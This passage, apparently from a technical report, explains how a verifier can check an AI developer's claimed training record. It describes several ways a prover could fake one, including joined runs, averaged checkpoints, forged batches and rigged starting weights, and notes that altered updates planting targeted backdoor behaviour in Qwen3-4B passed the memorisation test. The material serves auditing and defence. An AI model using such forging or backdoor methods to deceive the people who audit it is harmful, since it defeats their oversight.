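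The derivation assumes that the threshold would have been the same after honest training and that the prover chose the skipped passages at random. If the first assumption is wrong, the equation in step 3 fails, but the inequality still holds because the second term cannot be negative. The second assumption matters more. If the prover skipped passages of a kind whose jumps rarely fall below the threshold, fewer than κ · p of them will show up, and λ can be smaller than the share the prover skipped.

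Chance can also make λ too small. In the example, the verifier expects 10 low passages out of 1,000 from an honest segment and 14.5 if the prover skipped 5%. The count varies by three or four from sample to sample, so the verifier will often miss the difference in a single segment. If the prover skipped 5% of every segment, the verifier would easily see it in the average over all 1,000 segments.

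### The skipped-data experiments

Choi and colleagues tested the bound on GPT-2 by leaving out 0%, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. They computed λ from 1% of the training data and repeated this with 20 random seeds. λ was close to zero for honest training and consistently separated honest segments from those with even 5% of the data missing. One per cent of a segment was about 4,800 passages of 1,024 tokens, which helps to explain why such a small gap was visible. When half of a segment's data was missing, the jumps formed two separate humps, one for the passages the model had trained on and one for the rest.

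Some of the measured values were slightly below the true skipped share, so the measure is not a strict upper bound. Choi and colleagues attribute this to sampling. The skipped passages do not fall below the threshold at a rate of exactly p, and when f is close to zero, nothing makes up the shortfall.

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues report the same test on the Pythia models. They found that λ was a tight bound for honest training at 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not at 70 million. On the largest model, the bound loosened as the distance between checkpoints grew, but with 5,000 updates between checkpoints it was still about 0.05 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. At p = 0.1, this means only about one trained passage in 200 fell below the threshold. A prover that stores checkpoints infrequently can therefore still take the test.

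These checks take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. For each segment in the 1,000-segment example, the verifier would evaluate 1,000 declared passages at two checkpoints, 1,000 held-out passages at one (it already has their losses from the previous checkpoint), and 1,000 training passages from anywhere in the run, which are used for a related test of the data order. That makes 4,000 evaluations for a segment of 100,000 passages, or 4%, and evaluating a passage takes a third of the computation of training on it. The 1.3% excludes any segments the verifier re-runs.

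In 2026, Liu and Sharma compared this test with their own protocol, which combines hashing during training with re-runs of about 1% of the updates. They swapped declared sequences for undeclared ones, added sequences and removed sequences. Their protocol detected more of these changes, including the additions, which a test for traces of declared data tends to miss. But it also requires much more of the prover, who has to run special software throughout training. On a model with 2 billion weights, training took up to 19% longer. Choi and colleagues' test requires only the record and checkpoints, which developers mostly keep anyway.

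### How quickly the trace fades

The 2023 experiments showed that the trace exists but gave little information about its size. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) examined individual batches more closely. In a run of about 100,000 updates, the experiment replaced whole batches with other data of the same kind at nine points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and tracked the loss on the inserted batches. The loss fell as soon as the model trained on a batch but reached its lowest point only about 25 updates later. It then rose back towards the level of a model that had never seen the batch.

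By the time a checkpoint is saved, the signal from each batch in its segment has therefore faded by a different amount. With 100 updates per segment, as in the 1,000-segment example, the first batch has had 99 updates to fade and the last has had none. A verifier that wants the strongest signal from a few passages might do best to take them from batches shortly before the checkpoint, but it would then learn nothing about the early part of the segment.

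In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) worked out which settings control the fading. They measured the loss of finished models on every training batch, in the order of training. A model that retained all its batches equally well would produce a flat curve. Most of the 600 curves they collected, from models with between 111 million and 3.9 billion weights, had a valley somewhere in the later part of training.

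The position of the valley depends mainly on the learning rate and on weight decay. AdamW, the most common update rule for large language models, shrinks every weight slightly at each update, by a factor that depends on a constant w. As a result, the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the coefficient

cᵢ = ηᵢw · (1 − ηᵢ₊₁w) · (1 − ηᵢ₊₂w) · … · (1 − η_T w)

where ηᵢ is the learning rate at update i and T is the last update. The first factor is small if the learning rate was low when the model saw the batch. Each of the others removes a little more of what that update contributed. If ηw stays at 0.0001, for instance, an update loses 63% of its weight in the sum over the next 10,000 updates.

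The coefficient alone overstates how well a model retains its early batches, because the rest of the network changes after the model sees them. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the square root of the coefficient by a power of t, the fraction of training completed when the model saw the batch. They fitted the correction on models with 111 million weights, and it predicted the shape of the curve for models with up to 3.3 billion weights, with a correlation of about 0.98 between prediction and measurement.

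### Low learning rates

Most developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the formula implies that data from this period leave a faint trace. In one of Bergsma and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The loss on new text then fell quickly, but the finished model did best on batches from before the learning rate dropped and worse on later ones.

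Meta's Llama 3 is an extreme case. Its developers trained the largest version, which has 405 billion weights, on mathematics problems at the end of the run and saw no improvement on similar problems. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this phase covered 40 million tokens in batches of 16 million, or about three updates, while the learning rate fell from an already tiny value to zero. The model retained almost nothing from these batches. A verifier who computed λ for them would probably get a value close to 1, as if Meta had skipped the data.

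Choi and colleagues saw a milder form of this in Pythia. At 70 million weights, the jumps of trained and held-out passages overlapped closely over the last 18 checkpoints, but the two were still easy to tell apart at 1 billion weights.

They attribute the difference to model size, but Bergsma and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. The trace shrinks as the number of training tokens per weight grows, and models of very different sizes have similarly strong traces if that ratio is the same. All the Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per weight for the smallest and 300 for the one with a billion weights. GPT-2 had only 71 tokens per weight, and λ worked well on it although it was not much larger than the smallest Pythia. If the ratio matters more than size, verifiers should worry less about small models than about models trained on a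 lot of data for their size. Open-1B, with about 240 tokens per weight, would be close to the billion-weight Pythia model, on which the test worked.

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Bergsma and colleagues varied the number of experts from 1 to 32 in their smallest model and found that the trace was stronger with more experts, apparently because each expert saw fewer tokens. This is encouraging for the test, although nobody seems to have computed λ for such a model.

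A verifier could use the declared learning rate and weight decay to predict where the trace ought to be weak, and reserve its budget for re-running those segments. A weak trace also tends to mean that the data had little effect on the model. Bergsma and colleagues trained ten copies of a 610-million-weight model, placing the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The copies that saw this text where the trace was strongest ended up with the lowest loss on such text. The test may therefore miss a prover who skips declared data during the last few updates, but the model would have learnt little from those data anyway. That reassurance does not apply if the prover has lied about the learning rate.

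### Traces of the data order in a finished model

The memorisation score requires checkpoints saved during the run. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that the finished model also carries a trace of the order in which it saw its data. A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing remains faintly visible under newer writing. They designed the method to help a developer prove that somebody else's product was built on its model, but a verifier can use it too.

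One test takes a sample of n training passages and computes the rank correlation between the log-probability the model gives each passage and the passage's position in training. The correlation is positive if later passages tend to be more probable. The test needs no held-out set because the random shuffle of the training data supplies the baseline. If the model had nothing to do with the run, the order of the passages would be random relative to their log-probabilities, and the correlation would be close to zero, with a known margin of error. This gives an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least this strong.

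The correlations are very small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but they can be detected with enough passages. A correlation r over n passages is about r√n standard errors from zero, so a correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is ten standard errors away. Subtracting the log-probabilities that an unrelated reference model gives to the same passages removes much of the variation in their difficulty, which reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of about ten. For a fixed number of tokens, the signal was strongest at the beginning of each training example.

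This method has already contradicted a published claim about training data. According to EleutherAI's documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers had been using to study how training works, was trained on the deduplicated Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues found no correlation between the model and the order of that data (p = 0.91), but a very strong one with the order of the original Pile (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰). An earlier release under the same name did match the deduplicated order, so somebody most likely uploaded the wrong file.

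The trace survives a great deal of further training. One Pythia model still showed the order of its first 70,000 updates after 70,000 more. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned (trained further for particular uses) from Pythia or OLMo. All but six gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the weakest results came from models that had lost much of their quality along with the trace, as their loss on the original kind of text had risen from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6.

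That persistence limits what a verifier can learn from the method. All those fine-tuned models had trained on data beyond the declared order, and nearly all of them passed. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that the declared run is part of the model's history, but it doesn't show what else is. A correlation over the whole run is also weak evidence about any particular segment, since it would hardly change if the prover skipped 5% of the passages. The p-value is valid only if the order was random. A list that the prover sorted after the run would show a correlation even if the model had never trained on it, so the verifier needs proof that the order was fixed beforehand.

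### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity might retain more information than loss and probability, which summarize its output. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with meaningless strings so that the model could not use what it had already learned about these people. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as it processed a new question about each person.

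A linear classifier could tell from these activations whether a person belonged to the first set or the last with about 90% accuracy, including for people it had not been trained on. The researchers found that differences in the model's confidence and in the size of the activations explained little of this accuracy. When they trained the model for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

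Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to a verifier, who has to check a training record's claims about exact passages. Every person appeared in both training stages, with different questions in each, and the classifier had to identify the stage in which the model had seen a particular question. Its accuracy was only about 60%, and it dropped to chance after mixed training. The lasting trace seems to depend more on the subject of the text than on the text itself.

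These results come from fine-tuning models of at most 8 billion weights on artificial data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a direction found through fine-tuning might also reveal something about the order of the original training data, but they have not tested this. For now, loss is the better tool for checking batches.

### Repeated and duplicated data

Some runs make several passes, called epochs, through their data. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for two epochs, reshuffling the data for the second, and the scores still peaked at the right checkpoints in both. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained very small models for ten epochs and could usually detect the order of the last four or five. They also recovered the first epoch's order from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model that had since trained on another 544 billion tokens.

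The bound λ is less certain in later epochs. A passage that the prover skips in the second epoch differs from a held-out one because the model saw it in the first. As the effect of that earlier training fades, the passage's loss should fall more slowly than the held-out average, or even rise. That would push more skipped passages below the threshold and make λ larger, so the bound should hold, though this is inferred, not measured. After many epochs, the model may have memorised a passage so well that another repetition hardly changes its loss. Choi and colleagues expect that their tests would need adjusting for image models, which often train for many epochs on less data.

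Undeclared duplicates cause a worse problem. If every passage in a segment appears twice, a prover could train on only one copy of each. Half the declared training would be missing, but the model would still have just seen every passage in the record. λ would therefore stay near 0.10, its value in an honest run, while κ is 0.5. The bound fails because the skipped copies do not behave like held-out passages. The verifier can find exact copies by comparing hashes, and near-copies with more effort. Re-running the segment would also expose the missing updates. None of the 2023 experiments tested λ on data with known duplicates, and the Pythia models that Choi and colleagues chose had trained on deduplicated text.

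### Held-out text of a different kind

The comparison depends on the held-out passages differing from the declared ones only in that the model has not trained on them. The jump cancels any constant difference in difficulty, but two other differences remain.

The model may be improving faster on one kind of text than on another. If the segment contains code, the held-out set does not, and the model is getting better at code in general, even skipped code passages will show large improvements.

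The jumps may also vary more in one group than in the other, which can make a cheating prover look honest or an honest one look suspicious. Loss on short passages is noisier, for example, because it is averaged over fewer tokens. Suppose that jumps follow a normal distribution and that the held-out jumps are spread twice as widely as the segment's jumps would be without training. Only 0.5% of skipped passages then fall below the 10% threshold, so a prover who skipped the entire segment would get a λ of about 0.05, better than the honest prover's 0.10 in the earlier example. If the held-out jumps are spread half as widely instead, that honest prover's λ rises to about 0.46.

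Choi and colleagues avoid this by taking the held-out set from the end of the prover's own shuffled data, so the split between training and held-out passages is random. A prover that secretly trained on the held-out passages would probably only hurt itself, because the jumps on those passages would rise, which would raise the threshold.

A single shuffle is not enough if the mix of data changes during the run. Many developers now save mathematics, code or especially good text for the end. For instance, the last 5.7% of OLMo 2 13B's training used such a mix, according to Bergsma and colleagues. A held-out set that represents the whole run would be a poor match for those segments, where the learning rate is usually low and the trace is already faint. The prover would have to set aside passages from each stage's data before training begins.

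## How a training record can be faked after the fact

The memorisation test starts from the record the prover hands over, and a dishonest prover can falsify that record after training ends. By then it has the finished weights and all the real checkpoints. If it also knows which checks the verifier will run, it can spend months preparing a record that passes them.

### Faithfulness and uniqueness

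Choi and colleagues require a training record to be faithful and unique. A record is faithful if the reported steps lead from each checkpoint to the next. It is unique if nobody can feasibly find another faithful record, with different data, that leads to the same final weights.

A verifier can test faithfulness one segment at a time. It can settle any doubtful segment by replay, re-running it from its first checkpoint and comparing the result with the reported one. Uniqueness is harder to test because it concerns all the records the prover did not hand over. Replaying the whole run would not establish uniqueness, since a second record could be just as faithful as the true one.

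The simplest way to fake a training record is to list the finished weights as the starting weights. This record contains no training steps, so a replay would find no errors. To exclude it, the verifier needs a rule about which runs are acceptable, such as requiring training to start from random weights, and a way to confirm that the prover followed the rule.

A false record can also contain real training steps but list the wrong batches for them, because an update depends on its batch only through the average gradient. In a model with a single weight, a batch of two examples with gradients of 1 and 3 has an average gradient of 2, and so does a batch of two examples with gradients of 2 each. Both batches move the weight by the same amount, so the prover could list either one. In a larger model, the averages have to match for every weight at once.

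Some models can't have unique training records. For example, a linear model with enough data ends up near the same weights whatever weights it starts from. Large neural networks end up with many different sets of weights, partly because renumbering the hidden units of a layer changes the weights but not what the network computes. A layer with 1,000 hidden units allows more than 10^2,567 such renumberings. Choi and colleagues argue from this that training from a random start is extremely unlikely to produce one particular set of final weights. Their argument is informal and assumes that the renumbered versions lie far apart.

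### Training on a disclosed test batch

Suppose that, before the prover has fixed its weights, the verifier names the 10,000 passages it will use to measure the loss. The prover can train on them briefly and then submit the model. The claim that the passages were held out is then false, and so is the outcome claim.

A model trained on the verifier's disclosed test passages passes the test on them but fails a test on fresh passages from the same source. If its loss is 2.45 on the disclosed passages and 2.60 on the fresh ones, with a standard error of 0.005 for each, the gap is about 21 times its standard error. This comparison is in effect a memorisation test on the verifier's own text. A memorisation test on the declared data would not expose the undeclared training, because the prover did train on the declared data as well. Liu and Sharma therefore treat contamination with test questions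 as a case of undeclared data.

### Copied and distilled models

A prover who presents somebody else's model as its own can pass every performance test with the weights alone. To support the false claim that it trained the model, it also needs starting weights, checkpoints and data that appear to explain the final weights, so it has to combine the copy with one of the other fakes. The real developer may be able to show that the model carries a trace of the order in which the developer trained on its data.

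Distillation means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one. A prover who has done this has a real run with real checkpoints. If the prover declares the existing model's outputs as the training data, the record is accurate and omits only where the text came from and how much computation went into the model that generated it. Neither replay nor the memorisation test can reveal the missing information.

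If the prover declares unrelated web text instead, both checks should detect it. The memorisation test could still miss a common form of distillation, in which the new model is trained on ordinary text to match the existing model's probabilities for each next token. The new model could pass the test because it had seen the declared passages, and only a replay with the declared loss function would show that it had learned from something other than the text itself.

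### Joined runs

A prover may have one run it is willing to show and another that produced the model it wants approved but used data it wants to hide. It can report the beginning of the first run and the end of the second as a single run. This requires two real runs of the same architecture. Every segment in the record is then genuine except the one at the join. In a record of 1,000 segments, a verifier who replays ten at random would miss the false one 99% of the time.

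Choi and colleagues simulated a faked record with GPT-2 by switching to a second run after the ninth checkpoint. The distance between consecutive checkpoints, which changes gradually in an honest run, jumped at the join. The memorisation scores also changed abruptly. In an honest run, a checkpoint still carries fading traces of several earlier segments, but checkpoints after the join carried no traces of the segments before it. A verifier could use either sign to find which segment to replay.

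The join can be even easier to hide if the verifier looks only at separate segments. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, as described, would let a scientist commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another. The verifier can prevent this with little computation by checking that the hash of the weights at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the final hash matches that of the submitted model.

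### Invented checkpoints

A prover can avoid the jump in distance by inventing checkpoints between the two runs, so that the weights appear to move in small steps. The invented checkpoints can be weighted averages of two real ones. The prover can compute these averages from the two endpoints alone, without doing the training that the record claims connects them.

In Choi and colleagues' simulation, GPT-2 was trained honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, and every checkpoint between that one and the last was a weighted average of the two. The researchers chose the averages so that the validation loss showed no irregularity. This is possible because the loss changes continuously along the line between two sets of weights. If it is 3.4 at one end and 2.9 at the other, every value in between occurs somewhere on the line. A smooth curve of validation loss is therefore very weak evidence that the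 checkpoints came from training.

However, the invented checkpoints lacked the usual memorisation pattern, a peak in the scores of their own data, because averaging two sets of weights does not involve the passages declared for the segment. A 1% sample of the data was enough to show that the peak was missing.

A prover could try to restore the pattern by training each invented checkpoint on the declared passages. Choi and colleagues expect the extra weight movement to show in the distances between checkpoints, but they did not test this. They also warn that a prover might hide large movements by using a lower learning rate than it declares, and that a combination of fakes might pass checks that catch each one alone.

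Su and colleagues manipulated updates to change a model's answers on chosen inputs, and the memorisation test did not lower their success rate. On Qwen3-4B, an open language model, they succeeded for 86% of the targets, both with no check and when the updates had to pass the test. Their version of the test covered stretches of only ten updates, so it was not a trial of Choi and colleagues' full protocol. But I would expect a longer stretch to give the same result, because the prover really did train on the declared data. Choi and colleagues had already said that their methods do not catch backdoors.

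### A convenient start

A run that ends at the target weights is much easier to construct if it starts close to them. The prover must already know the target weights to do this. It can then choose starting weights near them, falsely claim that these were random, and train on harmless data. It reports everything else correctly, so all segments pass both the memorisation test and replay.

A held-out batch exposes the crudest fake, in which already trained weights are presented as the start of the run. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an untrained model that spreads its predictions evenly has a loss of about 10.8, so a loss of 3 at checkpoint 0 would show that somebody had already trained those weights. The test can't detect starting weights that perform as badly as random ones but still make the target easy to reach.

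Researchers disagree about whether statistical tests can reliably detect false starting weights. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the starting weights fit the distribution the prover says it drew them from. They regard false starting weights as weak fakes that such tests can detect. Choi and colleagues consider the tests too loose, citing a 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues that exploited the choice of starting weights.

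Choi and colleagues have the stronger argument. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores which weight has which value, so shuffling all of a trained network's weights would destroy the network without changing the test result. Initial weights are convenient for a forger mostly because of how their values are arranged. A more reliable defence is to generate the initial weights from a seed that the prover cannot freely choose.

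Some honest runs begin with an existing model instead of random weights. Chang and colleagues require that model to have an honest record of its own, so the verifier may have to follow a chain of records back to a random start.

### Data made or reordered to fit

A prover who already has a sequence of checkpoints can look for data that would produce it in training. The prover might construct new examples, alter real ones slightly or reorder real ones. The declared data are then false, whether the weights are genuine or invented. The prover must know the checkpoints beforehand, because the effect of a batch depends on the weights when the batch is applied.

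Zhang and colleagues (2022) faked a training record by inventing a series of checkpoints and altering public images so that training on them appeared to produce those checkpoints. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) reviews later work. Fang and colleagues found that the attack failed when checkpoints were close together, and proposed a related one that declares an extremely small learning rate, so that the data hardly matter. Both attacks require the prover to know how much error the verifier will tolerate, and rely on updates close to zero, which a verifier might notice. Fang and colleagues also tried to reach chosen final weights by reordering ordinary data and found that this was unlikely to succeed. It is still unknown whether two different sequences of checkpoints with normal-sized updates can lead to the same model.

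The memorisation test is probably a poor defence against false data made to fit the training record. Under the simple update rule, a small step on a batch lowers its average loss by about η times the squared length of its gradient. If a false batch has the same gradient as the real one, its loss falls by the same amount, even though the model never trained on it. Choi and colleagues did not test this. They rely instead on a seed to fix the data order, which forces the prover to choose the data before it knows the weights that the data will update.

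### A classification of fakes

Chang and colleagues classify fake training records in disputes over who owns a model. They assume the thief has the stolen weights, the owner's training data and the complete training code, including the seed. The thief wants to produce a convincing record with less computation than the owner used for training.

Chang and colleagues distinguish fakes by the order in which the thief makes the parts. In a forward fake, the thief chooses the data and the training program, then runs them to get the checkpoints. In a reverse fake, the thief makes the checkpoints, then looks for data and a training program that would explain them. They also ask whether the declared data are an honest sample of the kind of data the record describes.

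| | Honest sample of data | Fabricated data |
|---|---|---|
| **Forward** | The training program contains the stolen weights and moves towards them whatever the data | More risk of detection and no benefit to the thief |
| **Reverse** | The thief invents checkpoints and declares settings under which the data have almost no effect | The thief invents checkpoints that no real data would produce |

Choi and colleagues' averaged checkpoints belong in the bottom right cell. Fakes in that cell are mostly useful in disputes where the verifier isn't allowed to see the training data, perhaps for privacy reasons. Earlier schemes for such cases judged the checkpoints by statistics alone, and Chang and colleagues show that this approach is fragile. Using an image classifier saved every five passes through the data, they tested a scheme that measures six properties of the checkpoints. Five had the same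 value in the honest and forged records. The sixth, the largest distance between consecutive checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in the honest record, but it was 0.021 there and 0.019 in the forged one.

Their own defence starts from the observation that the thief's data did not really determine the checkpoints. They express this with mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reveals about Y. If D is the data and T the sequence of checkpoints, then for the fakes in the left column

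I(D_honest; T_honest) > I(D_forged; T_forged)

Nobody can measure these quantities directly for sequences of large networks, so the verifier constructs a small set of artificial examples such that training on them with the declared program reproduces stretches of the reported checkpoints. It then trains new networks on these examples and measures their accuracy on real test data. If real data shaped the checkpoints, the artificial examples should contain more of what the model learned from those data, and the new networks should be more accurate. The same reasoning applies to the right column, where the only data that could explain the checkpoints are unrealistic.

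Chang and colleagues tested this with three image classifiers on each of two standard datasets, comparing the honest record with seven forgeries. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest record's accuracy was always between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery. With smaller sets a forgery was often more accurate, and in one case the honest record's accuracy was only 0.54 times the forgery's. Forward fakes were usually the hardest to beat, since they resemble honest training most closely.

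This defence works for a court choosing between two records, one of them honest. A regulator usually has only one record and would not know what accuracy to expect from it. The underlying theory also assumes that a cheat uses less computation than an honest trainer, and that finding data to produce a given update takes more computation than calculating the update. But a prover hiding data that it used in its own run has no need to save computation.

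### The dispute over data forging

In 2022, Thudi and colleagues argued that a developer could use a false record to deny having trained on particular data. In this method, which they called data forging, the developer keeps all the real checkpoints but replaces each batch containing an unwanted example with a batch that lacks it and produces nearly the same update. If the record passes replay, the developer can reject a person's evidence that the model trained on their data, or pretend to have removed the data after a legal request without retraining the model.

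Thudi and colleagues supported this by proving that, if two datasets come from the same distribution, the probability that batches from one can stand in for batches from the other approaches 1 as the batch size grows. This is because the average gradient of a large random batch is close to the average over the whole distribution, whichever examples the batch contains.

Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier with the same seed, software and hardware should get exactly the same weights, so any error indicates cheating. They proved that the existing forging methods could not reach zero error. But a verifier often lacks the original hardware and has to accept some error, so whether it can detect a forgery depends on how large the errors are.

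Suliman and colleagues measured the ordinary error, which is the distance between the reported weights and the weights obtained by recomputing an update. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and film reviews, then recomputed each update ten times and recorded the largest distance. At the standard 32-bit precision, the error never exceeded about 10⁻⁶, and for one small image classifier it was about 10⁻⁸. Lower precision increased the error, which reached 6 × 10⁻⁴ with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that developers use to speed up training.

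They then tried to forge batches by the published methods. When they had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as normal at 32-bit precision and in float16, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16. A verifier who knows the normal error would easily reject such a record.

The results for a single replaced example were much less consistent. In batches of 2,000 at 32-bit precision and batches of 100 in float16, the errors ranged from about 10 to nearly 100,000 times the ordinary level. In batches of 100 in bfloat16, some were no larger than ordinary errors. Forging was easiest when the model already predicted the example well, because the example then contributed little to the update. But a developer who wants to deny training on an example has to replace it every time it occurs, including early in training, when its loss is usually high.

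The verifier also has to know what error to expect. In Suliman and colleagues' tests, a run on one type of graphics chip differed by about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated it on the same type. With deterministic settings, the error was zero on the same type but about 10⁻⁶ on a different type. A verifier who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest developer who used a different type of chip. Raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ would allow a forger's error to be 100 times as large.

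Better forging methods might make the errors disappear altogether, so Suliman and colleagues also asked whether two different batches can have exactly the same gradient. For a fully connected network and a single example with an ordinary class label, they proved that this is impossible. For a batch of b examples with d input values each, and d₁ units in the first hidden layer, they proved that infinitely many alternatives exist if

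d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

For a batch of 32 images with 784 pixels each and a layer of eight units, the left side of the condition is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so alternatives exist. With 100 units, the right side is 81,600, and the theorem no longer guarantees that alternatives exist. Larger batches make the condition easier to meet, but the layer must always have fewer units than each example has input values.

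These alternatives may contain pixel values that no image file allows. Nobody knows an efficient way to find one made up of valid images, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that doing so may be computationally infeasible. Text is even more restrictive because a passage must consist of whole tokens.

Later theory gives some support to the sceptics of forging. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible examples could imitate a given example's gradient to within ε. Under certain regularity conditions and for small enough ε, that share shrinks at least as fast as

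ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values in an example and r, which is smaller than d, depends on the model. With d = 100, r = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is 10⁻⁹⁸, ignoring constants. They conclude that a forger would need very unusual examples, which a verifier could look for with statistical tests.

That conclusion is less reassuring for web text, because the calculation assumes that examples vary continuously, and large text collections contain many near-copies of the same passage. A near-copy has almost the same gradient as the original and looks normal. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes two forging methods. In one, the developer controls the random sampling of replacement batches. In the other, the developer replaces an unwanted example with its closest neighbour of the same class. Fixing the data order in advance should stop the developer from picking favourable batches, but near-copies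 would remain in the dataset, so the verifier would have to search the declared data for passages similar to the disputed one.

Reproducible training code like Open-1B's has also weakened the objection to Baluta and colleagues' standard of zero error, because a verifier with different chips can still expect an exact match. For conventional runs, there is strong evidence that a developer can't use the published methods to replace whole batches unnoticed. The evidence is much weaker for replacing one passage among a thousand in a low-precision batch, which is closer to how developers train large language models. Suliman and colleagues' largest network had only 5.7 million weights, and they compared single updates. A verifier who replays 100 updates at a time also has to allow for accumulated errors.

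### Fakes and the checks that expose them

The table applies when the verifier has the declared data and all the checkpoints, and replays the segment in question. The entries for joined runs, invented checkpoints and altered updates draw on the experiments described above. Most of the other entries follow from how the checks work.

| Fake | Final loss on fresh text | Distances between checkpoints | Memorisation test on declared data | Replay | Start and order fixed by a seed |
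|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a disclosed test batch | Fails if the claimed loss is too low | Passes if the change is small | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Distilled model with other data declared | Passes | Passes | Fails, unless the model read the same passages | Fails | Can pass |
| Joined runs | Passes | Fails at the join | Fails after the join | Fails at the join | Can pass |
| Invented checkpoints | Passes | Passes if the steps are small | Fails | Fails | Can pass |
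| Copied weights or another convenient start | Passes | Can pass | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Data made or reordered to fit | Passes | Can pass | Probably passes | Depends on the error allowed | Fails |
| Altered updates | Passes | Passes if the change is small | Passes | Depends on the error allowed | Passes |

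## Fixing the model, data and order in advance

Many of the fakes described above, such as data made to fit existing checkpoints, require the prover to choose one part of the record after seeing another. A verifier can rule out much of this by requiring the prover to fix each part before it has the information needed to falsify that part.

### The order of moves

For the 1,000-segment run, the protocol has five steps.

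1. The prover commits to the data and settings. It publishes a hash that covers all the passages, the training code, the architecture, the learning-rate schedule and the rule that turns a seed into starting weights and a data order.
2. The parties fix the seed.
3. The prover trains the model and publishes a hash of each checkpoint, or a Merkle root for a group of them, soon after saving it.
4. The prover commits to the final weights.
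5. The verifier draws the test batches and the segments it will audit, using random values that did not exist before.

A prover who commits to its data only after training can write a dataset to suit the checkpoints. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that such a prover could wait until the verifier named the steps to check and make up data for those alone. If the verifier audits ten segments out of 1,000, a forger who must commit early has to make up 100 times as much data. Jia and colleagues had recommended that provers publish their data, but Fang and colleagues argue that a hash is enough. The prover can show the data to the verifier privately during the check.

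*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues for making this commitment in advance because later tests on the model cannot reliably show whether a particular record was in the training data.

The settings must be just as complete. Su and colleagues include the optimiser, the loss function, the batch size, the preprocessing, the number of steps and the stopping rule, so that both sides can work out the whole schedule of batches before training starts. The stopping rule matters because a prover who can stop at any time can submit whichever checkpoint scored best. Declaring the settings late would also let a prover use the fake that relies on a tiny learning rate.

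The seed has to be set after the prover commits to the data but before training starts. A prover that already has the final weights can search for a seed whose starting weights fit them. If it learns the seed before committing to the data, it can order the passages so that the shuffle puts each one where the prover wants it.

If the trainer provides checkpoint hashes only at the end of the run, it can invent checkpoints that lead smoothly to the final weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits at the end of every epoch to the weights, the optimiser's state, the batch order and the state of any random alterations to the data. The verifier can draw segments from an epoch as soon as the trainer has committed to it, and the trainer can then delete the other checkpoints. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

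If step 5 came earlier, the prover could train on the test batches and be honest only in the segments it knew the verifier would audit.

Scientists have a similar reason to fix their methods early, since a researcher who has seen the data can adjust the analysis until it gives the desired result. *TOPO* (2024) proposes that researchers freeze their analysis code before the data are available and later publish a proof that they ran it unchanged. They put the program's output into a Merkle tree in time order and publish the hashes along its left edge, which cover the first block of output, the first two, the first four, and so on. A reader can rerun as much of the analysis as their resources allow and compare the result with the matching hash.

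Partial checks that always start at the beginning of a training run are weak, because a prover could do the first half of the training honestly and make up the rest, and only a complete re-run would expose it. Drawing segments at random from the whole run avoids this weakness.

### A seed made from the data

Choi and colleagues tie the seed to the data by computing it as

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

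where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples in some initial order, H is a public hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. The last item, r, is a 32-bit number that the prover chooses, which allows it to run several experiments on the same data.

Two public pseudorandom generators then expand the seed. One produces the starting weights, and the other produces a permutation of the dataset, the order in which the prover has to train. The prover holds out the passages at the end of the permutation as the validation subset. If the prover in the example lists 100,010,000 passages, it trains on the first 100 million in the permuted order and holds out the last 10,000.

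The verifier needs only the hashes of the passages to recompute the seed. It then regenerates the starting weights and rejects the record if they differ from checkpoint 0. The random number generator has to produce the same numbers on the verifier's chips as on the prover's. Donaghy and colleagues achieve this with a generator that computes the value at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides up the work.

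Suppose the prover finishes training and then wants to replace one embarrassing passage with harmless text. The new passage has a different hash, so the seed changes, and so do all the starting weights and the entire data order. Only about one passage in 1,000 would land in the same segment as before, which is the rate expected by chance. The prover's real checkpoints would fit the new order no better than they fit any other random order.

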